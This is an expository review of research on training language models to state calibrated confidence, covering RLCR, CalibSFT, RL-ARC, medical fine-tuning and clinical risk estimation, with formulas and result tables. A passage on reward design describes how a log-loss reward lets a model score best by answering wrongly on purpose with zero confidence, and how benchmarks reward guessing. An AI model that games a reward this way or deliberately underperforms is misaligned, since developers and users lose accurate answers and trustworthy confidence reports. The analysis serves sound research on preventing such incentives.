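Suppose a patient with stomach pain has a 60% chance of having appendicitis and a 40% chance of having gastroenteritis. In pretraining, a model's loss is lowest when it gives the two answers those probabilities. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one instead favours answering appendicitis every time. The average reward for doing so is 0.60, compared with 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 for answering appendicitis in 60% of runs and gastroenteritis in 40%. The reward therefore pushes token probability and sample agreement towards 100% for an answer that is still right only 60% of the time. It does not correct stated confidence, which has no effect on the score.

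In an early example, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) reported that the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT-4's token probabilities on part of MMLU rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after the later stages of training.

When the reward comes from human preferences, developers usually train a separate reward model to predict which of two answers people would choose. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models tended to give higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, whatever their quality, so a chatbot trained on these scores learns to sound confident.

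Benchmarks give developers a similar incentive. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most widely used tests give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses will outrank an equally knowledgeable one that sometimes says it doesn't know. They propose telling the model in advance the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

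Rewarding a model for declining to answer teaches it less than training it to be calibrated would. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering had the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. When they later made the model answer every question and state its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.31, not much better than the 0.37 of a model trained with the ordinary reward. It had been trained to tell whether its chance of being right was above 50%, and a confidence score needs finer distinctions.

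### Training on the model's own record

To train a model by example, a developer needs to know what confidence the model should state for each question. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) derived this from the model's own answers.

The researchers ran GPT-4.1-mini ten times on each training question and recorded how many runs gave the most common answer. They grouped the questions by this level of agreement and used the answer key to find how often the most common answer was right in each group. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, an agreement of eight out of ten could correspond to an accuracy of only 35%. A training example from that group would consist of the question, the model's most common answer (right or wrong) and a confidence of about 0.35. After training on such examples, the model answers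 once and states its confidence straight away.

The team also randomly raised or lowered each confidence by up to 0.05, because ten runs produce only a few different levels of agreement. This made no measurable difference to ECE or AUROC, but the model used 81 different confidence values on trivia questions instead of 12.

| Test questions | Subject in training? | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
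|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | Yes | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | Yes | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Yes | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | No | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench (law) | No | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | No | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

For the first three rows, the team trained a separate model on each set and tested it on new questions from that set. For the last three rows, they trained one model on all three sets.

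The gains in the first three rows are probably larger than they would be on ordinary questions. GPT-4.1-mini often gave the same answer in all ten runs, so the team removed many of those questions from both the training and test sets, which left unusually hard ones. An overconfident model with an ECE of 0.75 on the arithmetic problems can have answered at most about a quarter of them correctly. The team used the whole medical set, so its more modest improvement is a better guide to what a clinic could expect. The subject was not entirely new to the model, though, because MMLU-Pro includes some questions on health.

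Accuracy hardly changed. The training answers were the model's own most common ones, so it learned nothing new about medicine or law from them, and the improvement in AUROC must come from the confidence scores.

Steyvers and colleagues also trained the model on raw agreement, without first converting it to observed accuracy. ECE on MMLU-Pro after training was 0.31, compared with 0.05 when the conversion was used. AUROC across the three training subjects was about the same either way, so the conversion improved calibration but not discrimination, which came from the agreement itself. The conversion is recalibration done before training and, like other recalibration, it reflects accuracy on one set of questions. That may be why calibration got worse on TruthfulQA even as the ranking of answers improved. If so, refitting a rescaling map on questions of that kind would correct it.

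It helped to add a second training task, choosing which of two questions the model was more likely to answer correctly. With both tasks, ECE on the medical questions fell to 0.15 and AUROC rose to 0.79. On TruthfulQA, ECE was 0.13, still worse than before training. Llama-3.1-70B also did better at stating its confidence in single answers when the second task was added.

Models trained on only one of the two tasks, comparing questions or stating their confidence, did not get better at the other. If training had given a model general access to its own uncertainty, both skills should have improved together. The model seems instead to learn how to respond to a particular kind of request, so developers should train it with the kind that users will make.

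### A training set without doubtful answers

Fine-tuning of this kind can fail completely if the examples are badly chosen. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment, whose design and stopping rule were fixed before the evaluation began. Gemma 3 4B, the small open model used, gave nearly every trivia answer close to the maximum confidence, and its AUROC was 0.554.

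Cacioli ran the model ten times on 2,000 trivia questions and set the target confidence for each question by the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. To avoid teaching the model errors, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions on which its most common answer was right. Almost all of these had a target near 95%. A model can fit such a training set by stating 95% every time, and this one did almost exactly that. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, so Cacioli stopped the project, as the preregistered rule required.

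Cacioli then put the 893 excluded questions back and trained the model again, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets in random order stayed at 0.501, so practice at stating a number does not alone explain the gain. But the model now gave one of two confidence values in almost every reply. It was right on 22.3% of the 494 answers it gave 5% confidence and on 77.1% of the 498 it gave 95%. These figures imply an ECE of about 0.18, so the model was poorly calibrated even though it distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

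Accuracy fell to 49.7%, about as far as in the first attempt. The first training set had no wrong answers, so those in the second are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop. On MMLU, however, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. The model had begun to format its multiple-choice answers differently, which may account for some of the rise. All the results from the second attempt are exploratory and come from one training run on one model.

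The explanation for the original failure is convincing, however. A model can't learn when to report low confidence from examples in which its confidence is always high. Steyvers and colleagues also had too many high-confidence examples, but they removed some of them and kept the low-confidence ones.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a target confidence for each question. The developer marks each answer right or wrong and rewards the model according to both the mark and the confidence it stated. Damani and colleagues call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a stated confidence of *q*, the reward is

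$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

This reward is the ordinary reward minus the squared error used in the Brier score. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and a wrong one scores 0 − 0.81 = −0.81.

If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The term (*q* − *p*)² is zero when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right and positive otherwise, so a model's average reward is highest when its stated confidence is accurate. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it states 60%, 0.24 if it states 95% and 0.20 if it states 20%.

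The highest possible reward is *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model still gains by finding better answers. Raising its chance of being right from 60% to 80% raises the reward from 0.36 to 0.64. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns nothing, which is less than any honest attempt with some chance of success.

The log loss also rewards accurate confidence, but it can make deliberate mistakes pay. If it replaces the squared error and the model states its true chance, the average reward is

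$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, scores 0. An answer with an even chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 on average, or about −0.19. An honest attempt scores better than a deliberate mistake only if it has more than about a 65% chance of being right, so on harder questions the model scores highest by answering wrongly on purpose.

Damani and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which a model saw at most five draws from five options and predicted the next one. With the log loss, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, which made its calibration perfect but its accuracy zero. With the squared error, its accuracy was 34.4% and its ECE was 0.02. The log loss did not cause this collapse on a realistic set of questions, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the squared error. Rewarding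 calibration alone, however, reduced accuracy on those questions to zero.

### What the reward achieved

In the main experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

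| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: ECE | Other tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, plus a second model trained to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
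| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The ordinary reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA, but mainly because accuracy rose towards the model's confidence, which was nearly always above 90%. On the other tasks, accuracy barely changed and ECE got worse. On CommonsenseQA, the ordinary model appeared well calibrated because it stated 85% to 100% confidence on everything and the models happened to be right about 90% of the time.

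RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination, with little loss of accuracy. The model writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with its answer before stating its confidence. This analysis reduced ECE on HotpotQA from 0.09 to 0.03. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis only reduced its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

RLCR's ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks was less than half the ordinary model's, but still large. None of the test sets was medical. On HotpotQA, the token probability of the ordinary model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's 0.69, so rescaling token probability would have worked about as well there. On the other tasks, token probability had an AUROC of only 0.60, clearly worse than RLCR's. RLCR also helped some models more than others, reducing ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B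 but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B.

### When a model rarely states low confidence

Reinforcement learning starts from a model's existing behaviour and can reward only the confidence levels the model states during training. Wang and colleagues sampled answers to mathematics questions from Qwen3-8B and two other small models. All three almost always stated one of a few high confidence values, even when their answers were wrong, and fewer than 5% of replies had a confidence below 50%.

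The paper's argument concerns the gradient, the direction and size of each training step. Suppose the model states confidence value *i* with probability *π<sub>i</sub>*, that this value earns an average reward of *u<sub>i</sub>*, and that the average over all the values it states is *ū*. The push towards value *i* is then

$$\text{push}_i=\pi_i\,(u_i-\bar u)$$

Training only weakly reinforces a confidence value that the model rarely states, however good that value would be. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of getting a question right. Its average squared error is 0.63 if it states 95% and 0.21 if it states 30%. If it states 95% in 99 attempts out of 100 and 30% in the other one, its average error across all attempts is 0.628, and the push towards 30% is 0.01 × (0.628 − 0.21), or about 0.004. If it stated each value half the time, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong. The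 training in this study compared eight attempts at each question, and the model learns nothing from a group about a value it did not try. A value with a 1% chance of being stated would be missing from 92% of such groups.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the model gave few different confidence values per question throughout training. This helps explain why its ECE fell without a rise in AUROC. The model could lower its average calibration error by moving between a few high values, without learning which answers were wrong. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics questions than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

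RLCR does better in the paper's own test results than in this training curve. Across eight sets of mathematics questions, the model's AUROC rose from 0.719 before training to 0.824 afterward, and it also improved on other subjects. Concentrated confidence limits what the model can learn from the reward, but the model still learns to rank its answers by how likely they are to be right.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each reply is scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The target confidence for a reply is halfway between its own score and the share of the 50 replies that were right. If 40 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.4. The average target is still 0.8, the model's accuracy on the question, and the model also learns to give its right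 replies higher confidence than its wrong ones.

About 61% of these targets were exactly 0 or 1, because the model always solved some questions and never solved others. Wang and colleagues therefore drew 349 examples for each target value, spaced a hundredth apart. The model learns confidence from all the replies but learns reasoning only from the correct ones. This addresses the concern behind Cacioli's filter without discarding the doubtful examples.

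| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Other subjects: ECE | Other subjects: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR alone | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Combining CalibSFT with RLCR gave the best results on every measure, with accuracy one to two points higher than RLCR alone. CalibSFT also improved the average ECE and AUROC of the four other reinforcement methods tested. Used alone, it made confidence on unfamiliar subjects better calibrated but worse at ranking answers, so the reinforcement stage is still needed.

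### A second confidence for the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, change the reward instead of the starting point. The model states one confidence in its answer, *a*, and another in the reasoning that led to it, *r*. The reward starts from that of RLCR and subtracts a penalty:

$$\text{penalty}=\begin{cases}\lambda_1(a-r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \lambda_2\,r^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

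The weights *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub> set the strength of each part. A right answer gets a smaller reward if the model's confidence in the answer differs greatly from its confidence in the reasoning. A wrong answer gets a larger penalty if the model had high confidence in its reasoning.

With Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics, RL-ARC had a higher AUROC than RLCR on similar questions (0.83 against 0.76) and nearly the same ECE (0.15 against 0.16). On unfamiliar tasks, RL-ARC had a lower ECE (0.17 against 0.22) and a higher AUROC (0.69 against 0.66). With Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC also had a lower ECE on unfamiliar tasks (0.16 against 0.20), but both methods had an AUROC of 0.54.

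With the extra penalty in the formula, the reward is no longer highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. If both weights are 1 and the answer has a 50% chance of being right, the reward is highest when the model states 40%. Models are usually overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, so lowering confidence across all answers can reduce ECE there without improving the ranking. Qwen2.5-7B shows this pattern. The higher AUROC of Qwen3-8B suggests that the second confidence can also add information.

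Lee and Lee also found a larger loss of accuracy with RLCR than Damani and colleagues had. A version of Llama-8B got 59.5% of mathematics questions right after training with the ordinary reward, but only 52.1% with RLCR. RL-ARC recovered some of the loss, reaching 56.7%. The RLCR formula guarantees that better answers earn a higher reward, but a model may take longer to find them when it is learning two things at once.

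Lee and Lee did not test RL-ARC against CalibSFT. Compared with RLCR on unfamiliar tasks, CalibSFT reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.31 to 0.18 and RL-ARC reduced it from 0.22 to 0.17, but the two comparisons used different test questions. A developer could combine the two methods, since CalibSFT comes before reinforcement learning and RL-ARC changes the reward used during it.

### Confidence training on medical images

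A model that answers questions about X-rays or scans can be confident even when it has hardly used the image and has picked the most likely option from the wording alone. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method designed to make confidence depend on the evidence.

The training used four versions of each multiple-choice question, pairing either the real image or a black one with either the original wrong options or new ones. The model answered each version ten times, and its share of right answers became the target for its confidence on that version. The training also encouraged differences in confidence between versions to match differences in accuracy. For example, if the model was right 80% of the time with the X-ray and 50% with a black image, its confidence should also fall by 30 points when the image was removed. One further term in the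 training loss pulled every confidence towards 50% to keep the model from drifting to the extremes, and another kept its answers close to those of the original model.

The team trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, on 4,000 questions from OmniMedVQA. They then tested it on new questions from OmniMedVQA and on two question sets it had not been trained on. The last column gives the Brier score the trained model would have received if it had reported the same confidence, equal to its accuracy, for every answer.

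| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 70.5% → 80.5% | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.628 → 0.926 | 0.219 → 0.111 | 0.157 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5% → 46.3% | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.533 → 0.640 | 0.445 → 0.243 | 0.249 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.8% → 23.4% | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.486 → 0.514 | 0.617 → 0.257 | 0.179 |

On OmniMedVQA, the trained model ranked its answers far better, but its calibration was slightly worse. SteerConf, a method that combines several replies to more and less cautious prompts, had a much lower ECE of 0.050 on the same questions but an AUROC of only 0.693. Senoglu and colleagues explain that such methods keep most scores close to the average accuracy, much as Model B did. The trained model is the better choice for a clinic that wants to find errors. Its Brier score was 0.111, compared with 0.196 for SteerConf. The clinic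 could correct the model's calibration afterwards by rescaling its scores.

The team saw the same trade-off when they removed the comparison between versions from the training. AUROC on OmniMedVQA fell by about a fifth, while ECE improved by about a tenth.

Some of the calibration gain on the unfamiliar sets may come simply from the pull towards 50%. In the version of MedGemma in the table, the term for this pull had four times the weight of the term that matched confidence to accuracy. With only those two terms, the best confidence would be 60% for an answer that is sure to be right and 40% for one that is sure to be wrong. The comparison between versions widens this range, but the results still fit this explanation, since ECE was lowest on PMC-VQA, where accuracy was close to 50%, and higher on both the easier and the harder set.

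On MedXpertQA, the hardest set, neither this method nor any of the alternatives was much better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The trained model's confidence was far less inflated than before, so a clinician would at least see that its confidence was low, but not which answers were right. Its Brier score was worse than that of giving every answer the same constant confidence. Both models in the study were small, and every question was multiple choice.

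### Training at the leading laboratories

Little public evidence shows whether leading laboratories train their current models this way. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that recent model reports lack calibration figures, so readers cannot tell whether calibration improved between versions. OpenAI's guessing rate fell between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which would be consistent with a training reward that penalises wrong answers more than declining to answer. But such a reward would teach a model when to decline, and the experiment with a reward for declining suggests that a model could learn this and still state its confidence poorly.

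Customers of a commercial model can do some confidence training if its provider offers fine-tuning. In 2025, Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini through OpenAI's programming interface, using only the text of its answers. RLCR, CalibSFT and RL-ARC require control over the training process, and their published tests all used open models. A hospital taking the supervised approach would need several hundred to a few thousand clinical questions with known answers, and would have to repeat the training whenever it moved to a new model.

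## Fine-tuning on clinical material

Omar and colleagues proposed domain-specific fine-tuning as one remedy. This can mean training a model on medical texts and exam questions so that it gets more answers right, or training it on clinical cases that also teach it when to be uncertain, such as notes that lack the evidence for a firm diagnosis. The first kind of training changes a model's confidence only as a side effect, and not always for the better.

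### How medical content can help or harm

More medical knowledge reduces a model's mistakes, so if its confidence stays the same, its overconfidence shrinks. Clinical notes also have their own abbreviations and style, and a model trained on many notes should misread fewer of them.

The argument against content training is about how fine-tuning works. Each training question comes with one right answer, to which the model gives a probability *p*. To reduce the log loss, each training step pushes that answer's score up in proportion to

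$$\text{push}=1-p$$

Fine-tuning pushes up *p*, the probability the model gives to the training answer. The push shrinks as *p* rises but reaches zero only when *p* is 1, so each further pass over the same question makes the model a little more confident in that answer.

Suppose ten training patients have similar symptoms, but six have appendicitis and four have gastroenteritis. A model that couldn't tell their notes apart would minimise its average loss, at 0.67, by giving appendicitis a probability of 60%. But a large model can memorise the notes by their incidental details and give each patient's actual diagnosis a probability near 100%, which brings its loss close to zero. A new patient with the same symptoms may then get a near-certain diagnosis that depends on which of the ten notes theirs most resembles.

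Models memorise training examples more easily when there are few of them. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that needs relatively little compute. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. *C-LoRA* (2025) reports that LoRA often makes models overconfident when training data are scarce.

### Skipping answers the model already knows

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models for Uncertainty Quantification*, Somers and Kim (2025) start from the premise that repeating a fact does not make it more correct. Their method updates the weights only when *p*, the probability the model assigns to the answer, is below a cut-off. If the cut-off were 80%, the training signal would be 1 − *p* below 80% and zero above it.

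Two copies of Llama-3.2 1B, a very small model, were fine-tuned on MMLU questions, one in the ordinary way and the other with conditional updates. Compared with the original model, the ordinary copy became more overconfident and the conditional copy more underconfident. This supports the argument about repeated pushes, because both copies started from the same weights and used the same dataset.

The underconfidence also makes sense, because training that stops at 80% can leave many answers near 80% even if the model gets nearly all of them right. The conditional copy's scores were spread more evenly, which Somers and Kim consider an advantage for later recalibration because rescaling cannot separate tied scores. However, MMLU is a general test, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a bigger model trained on clinical notes.

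### Medical models compared with general ones

The licensing-exam study included a medically tuned model, Llama OpenBio. It was right 59.2% of the time with a mean confidence of 77.9%, so it was overconfident by almost 19 points. Llama-3-70B was right 63.4% of the time with a mean confidence of 57.3%, so it was underconfident by 6 points. These figures can't be read as before and after medical training, because Omar and colleagues do not name the model that OpenBio's developers started from. The difference could come from another starting model or another training method. OpenBio's confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an estimated AUROC of about 0.50.

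Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, with UltraMedical, a version of it fine-tuned on medical data. In one task, each model was given a sentence from a patient's record and had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options. In the other, it had to decide whether a word in such a sentence was jargon that a layperson would be unlikely to understand.

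UltraMedical was less accurate than the general model on both tasks. It chose the right definition 74.1% of the time, compared with 76.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On the jargon task, where guessing would give 50%, it scored 53.1%, compared with 58.8%. Its high-confidence answers were also less reliable on both tasks.

On 368 items in the jargon task, UltraMedical was wrong and the general model was right. In all but one, UltraMedical labelled an ordinary word as jargon. The average margin between its two possible answers was 3.04 in log-odds, which corresponds to a confidence of about 95%. On another 197 items, only the general model was wrong, with an average margin of 1.64, or about 84%.

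Keng and Sun traced part of the problem to a bias towards the answer "jargon", which UltraMedical gave for words such as "tablet" and "addiction". The same parts of the network mattered most in both models, but UltraMedical gave more weight to those that favoured this answer. When Keng and Sun adjusted the weight of each part, UltraMedical's accuracy on this task rose to 56.1%, while the general model's fell by a percentage point.

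The two models have the same architecture and size, so this comparison isolates the effect of fine-tuning better than the one with OpenBio. It still can't separate the effect of medical content from that of UltraMedical's training procedure. Keng and Sun tried to train their own controlled version, but the results were too unreliable to use.

In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked four small open models 1,179 closed questions about medical images and had them state their confidence.

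| Model | Type | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | Medical | 44.28% | 0.495 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | General | 32.70% | 0.564 |
| Molmo | General | 27.68% | 0.519 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical, trained by reinforcement learning | 25.62% | 0.496 |

Du and colleagues compare LLaVA-Med with Molmo and suggest that supervised fine-tuning on medical data may harm calibration. But Molmo comes from a different model family. LLaVA-NeXT is more closely related to LLaVA-Med, since both use a Mistral language model, and the gap in expected calibration error (ECE) between those two is about 12 points, compared with 17 between LLaVA-Med and Molmo. MedVLM-R1, which is also a medical model, had the lowest ECE of the four, so the training method may matter more than the medical content. The ECE figures don't show how much of each gap is due to lower accuracy and how much to higher confidence.

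General models are overconfident about medical images too. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, and measured confidence by sample agreement. All eight were overconfident, by 19 to 34 points. One of them, a LLaVA-NeXT model with 7 billion parameters, had an ECE of 21%, compared with 33% for the LLaVA-NeXT model in Du and colleagues' study. The choice of questions and confidence measure can apparently shift ECE by as much as the difference between LLaVA-Med and LLaVA-NeXT.

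Byun and colleagues also found that Platt scaling reduced the ECE of stated confidence on closed questions from 0.243 to 0.038, averaged across the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. If clinical fine-tuning raises average confidence too far, a hospital could probably correct most of the excess with Platt scaling.

### Whether medical tuning still improves accuracy

In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) measured how much fine-tuning contributed to the accuracy of three small medical models. They removed the changes it had made to the weights and compared average accuracy on ten medical tests.

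| Medical model | Starting model | Accuracy with tuning | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Aloe-Alpha | Llama 3, pretrained only | 72.4% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta | Qwen2.5, pretrained only | 80.2% | 74.4% |
| MediPhi | Phi-3.5, already trained to follow instructions | 79.3% | 78.9% |

The Llama model's large gain probably came mostly from learning to answer in the required form, not from medical knowledge. Without the tuning, it scored 9.4% on CareQA, a multiple-choice test, which is worse than guessing. MediPhi is the fairest test because its starting model could already follow instructions. Tuning raised its average score by half a point but lowered its scores on the exam-style tests CareQA, MedMCQA and MedQA by 0.8 to 2.8 points.

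Larger general models do far better on such tests. All three medical models answered about 55% of MedMCQA questions correctly, while GPT-5 scored 91.1% on a different sample in Boie and colleagues' study. Much of that gap must come from model size, and some of these public questions may have been in GPT-5's training data. But a hospital choosing between a small medical model and a leading general one would face the same gap.

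Medical tuning also made little difference among larger models of equal size. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two general and two medical models, each with 70 billion parameters, diagnose patients from hospital notes. All four were right between 19.7% and 21.8% of the time, and the medical models had the lowest and the highest scores.

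When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on 17,057 notes of the kind used in the test, however, diagnostic accuracy rose by more than 68%, to at least a third. Accuracy therefore seems a weak reason to buy a ready-made medical model instead of a current general one, but still a strong reason to train a model on the work it will do. Hospitals often can't send patient notes to commercial models for privacy reasons, so their practical alternative to such training may be an open model with no tuning.

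### Training a model to notice missing evidence

General confidence training carries over to medicine to some extent, as GPT-4.1-mini's improvement on medical questions showed. A model can also learn from clinical cases which evidence a diagnosis requires.

Zhou and colleagues trained models called ConfiDx to recognize when a clinical note lacks enough evidence for a diagnosis. They collected official diagnostic criteria for 18 diseases of the heart, liver and hormonal system and marked the evidence for each criterion in the notes, mostly using AI agents whose work experts checked. They then hid some of the evidence in half of the notes. They labeled a note complete if its evidence met the criteria and uncertain if it did not. The models learned to give a diagnosis, explain it, classify the case as complete or uncertain, and explain what evidence was missing.

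This kind of uncertainty is a yes-or-no label for whether a note meets the criteria. It does not measure how likely the diagnosis is to be right, so a model can be correct about a patient whose case it labels uncertain. The study reports no calibration measure.

Zhou and colleagues scored the labels with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged notes that really are uncertain) with recall (the share of uncertain notes that the model flags):

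$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Before fine-tuning, the models flagged almost no notes. The best caught 5.7% of the uncertain ones, for an F1 of 0.102. The next table shows the results after fine-tuning. About half the notes in each test set are uncertain, so a model that flagged every note would have a precision of about 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.67.

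| Test notes | Recall | F1 | F1 from flagging every note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital, same diseases | 0.59–0.66 | 0.64–0.71 | 0.67 |
| Same hospital, new diseases | 0.47 on average | 0.50 on average | 0.67 |
| Another hospital, diseases from the training set | 0.50 on average | 0.57 on average | 0.67 |

F1 alone is a poor guide here, because a model can score well on it by flagging every note, which would be useless in a clinic. Recall and F1 together imply that at the other hospital, out of 100 uncertain and 100 complete notes, the models flagged about 50 of the uncertain ones and 25 of the complete ones, which is real but modest discrimination. For new diseases, the figures are about 47 and 42, hardly better than flagging notes at random. The models seem to have learned the criteria for the diseases they trained on, but not how to check evidence in general.

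Repeated training on the same notes had a surprisingly large effect on recall. Recall was 0.147 with a tenth of the training notes, and rose to 0.533 when Zhou and colleagues duplicated those notes to restore the original amount of training. Much of the improvement over the untrained models may therefore come from learning to use the uncertain label at all, which depends more on repetition than on the variety of notes.

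ConfiDx did better when it received the correct diagnosis and its criteria and only had to judge the evidence. On 20 published case reports, its accuracy was 80% to 90%, compared with 45% to 65% for five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. The larger models are now old, and each of the 20 cases accounts for five percentage points of the score.

The researchers also had clinicians diagnose 200 patients with diseases new to the model. ConfiDx received each clinician's diagnosis and then gave its own. It disagreed with 28 of the 38 wrong diagnoses and only 14 of the 162 right ones, so two-thirds of its disagreements were with wrong diagnoses. After the clinicians saw its output, their recognition of uncertain cases improved by 10.7%, but their diagnostic accuracy did not improve substantially.

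### Training risk estimates on similar patients

A doctor can't tell from the labels "certain" and "uncertain" whether a patient's risk is 2% or 20%. In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to estimate such risks from discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a Boston hospital. The models predicted five outcomes, including death within seven days of discharge.

They first fine-tuned a small clinical language model in the ordinary way, on notes paired with yes-or-no outcomes. They then froze it and used it to turn each note into a list of numbers. Thirty-two small networks take this list as input, and the average of their outputs is the predicted risk. Two extra terms in the loss are meant to improve these estimates.

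One term compares the model's uncertainty with its error on each patient. The uncertainty *u* is the entropy of the prediction, scaled to run from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for a risk of 50%. If *a* is the probability the model gave to what actually happened, the penalty before weighting is

$$-(1-a)\ln u-a\ln(1-u)$$

A predicted risk of 1% has an uncertainty of 0.08. The penalty for this prediction is 0.11 if the patient survives and 2.5 if the patient dies, so it is much larger when a confident prediction is wrong.

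The other term changes the right answer itself. For each note, the method finds the 100 or 200 most similar training notes and calculates *q*, the share of those patients who had the outcome. Together with the ordinary loss, the term has the effect of replacing the patient's own outcome *y* (1 or 0) with a target between *y* and *q*:

$$t=\frac{y+wq}{1+w}$$

The weight *w* is largest when the similar patients had mixed outcomes. A survivor who closely resembled patients who died therefore no longer has a target of exactly zero, which addresses the problem of training on one right answer per case. But *w* was at most 0.01 in the study, so if half of the similar patients died, the survivor's target would be only 0.005.

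The table gives the results for BioGPT, one of the three language models tested. The last column is the Brier score for giving every patient the average risk.

| Outcome | How common | AUROC, ordinary → CURA | Brier, ordinary → CURA | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.88% | 0.852 → 0.892 | 0.032 → 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 2.87% | 0.881 → 0.890 | 0.064 → 0.038 | 0.028 |
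| Death in hospital | 1.71% | 0.621 → 0.641 | 0.044 → 0.029 | 0.017 |
| More than a day in intensive care | 2.50% | 0.579 → 0.584 | 0.105 → 0.085 | 0.024 |
| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0.587 → 0.594 | 0.018 → 0.010 | 0.007 |

AUROC here measures how well the predicted risk ranks patients with the outcome above those without it. CURA improved the Brier score for every outcome without lowering AUROC. With the two other language models, the Brier score also improved, but AUROC hardly changed. For deaths within seven days, the term for individual patients accounted for most of the improvement, reducing the Brier score to 0.019 on its own.

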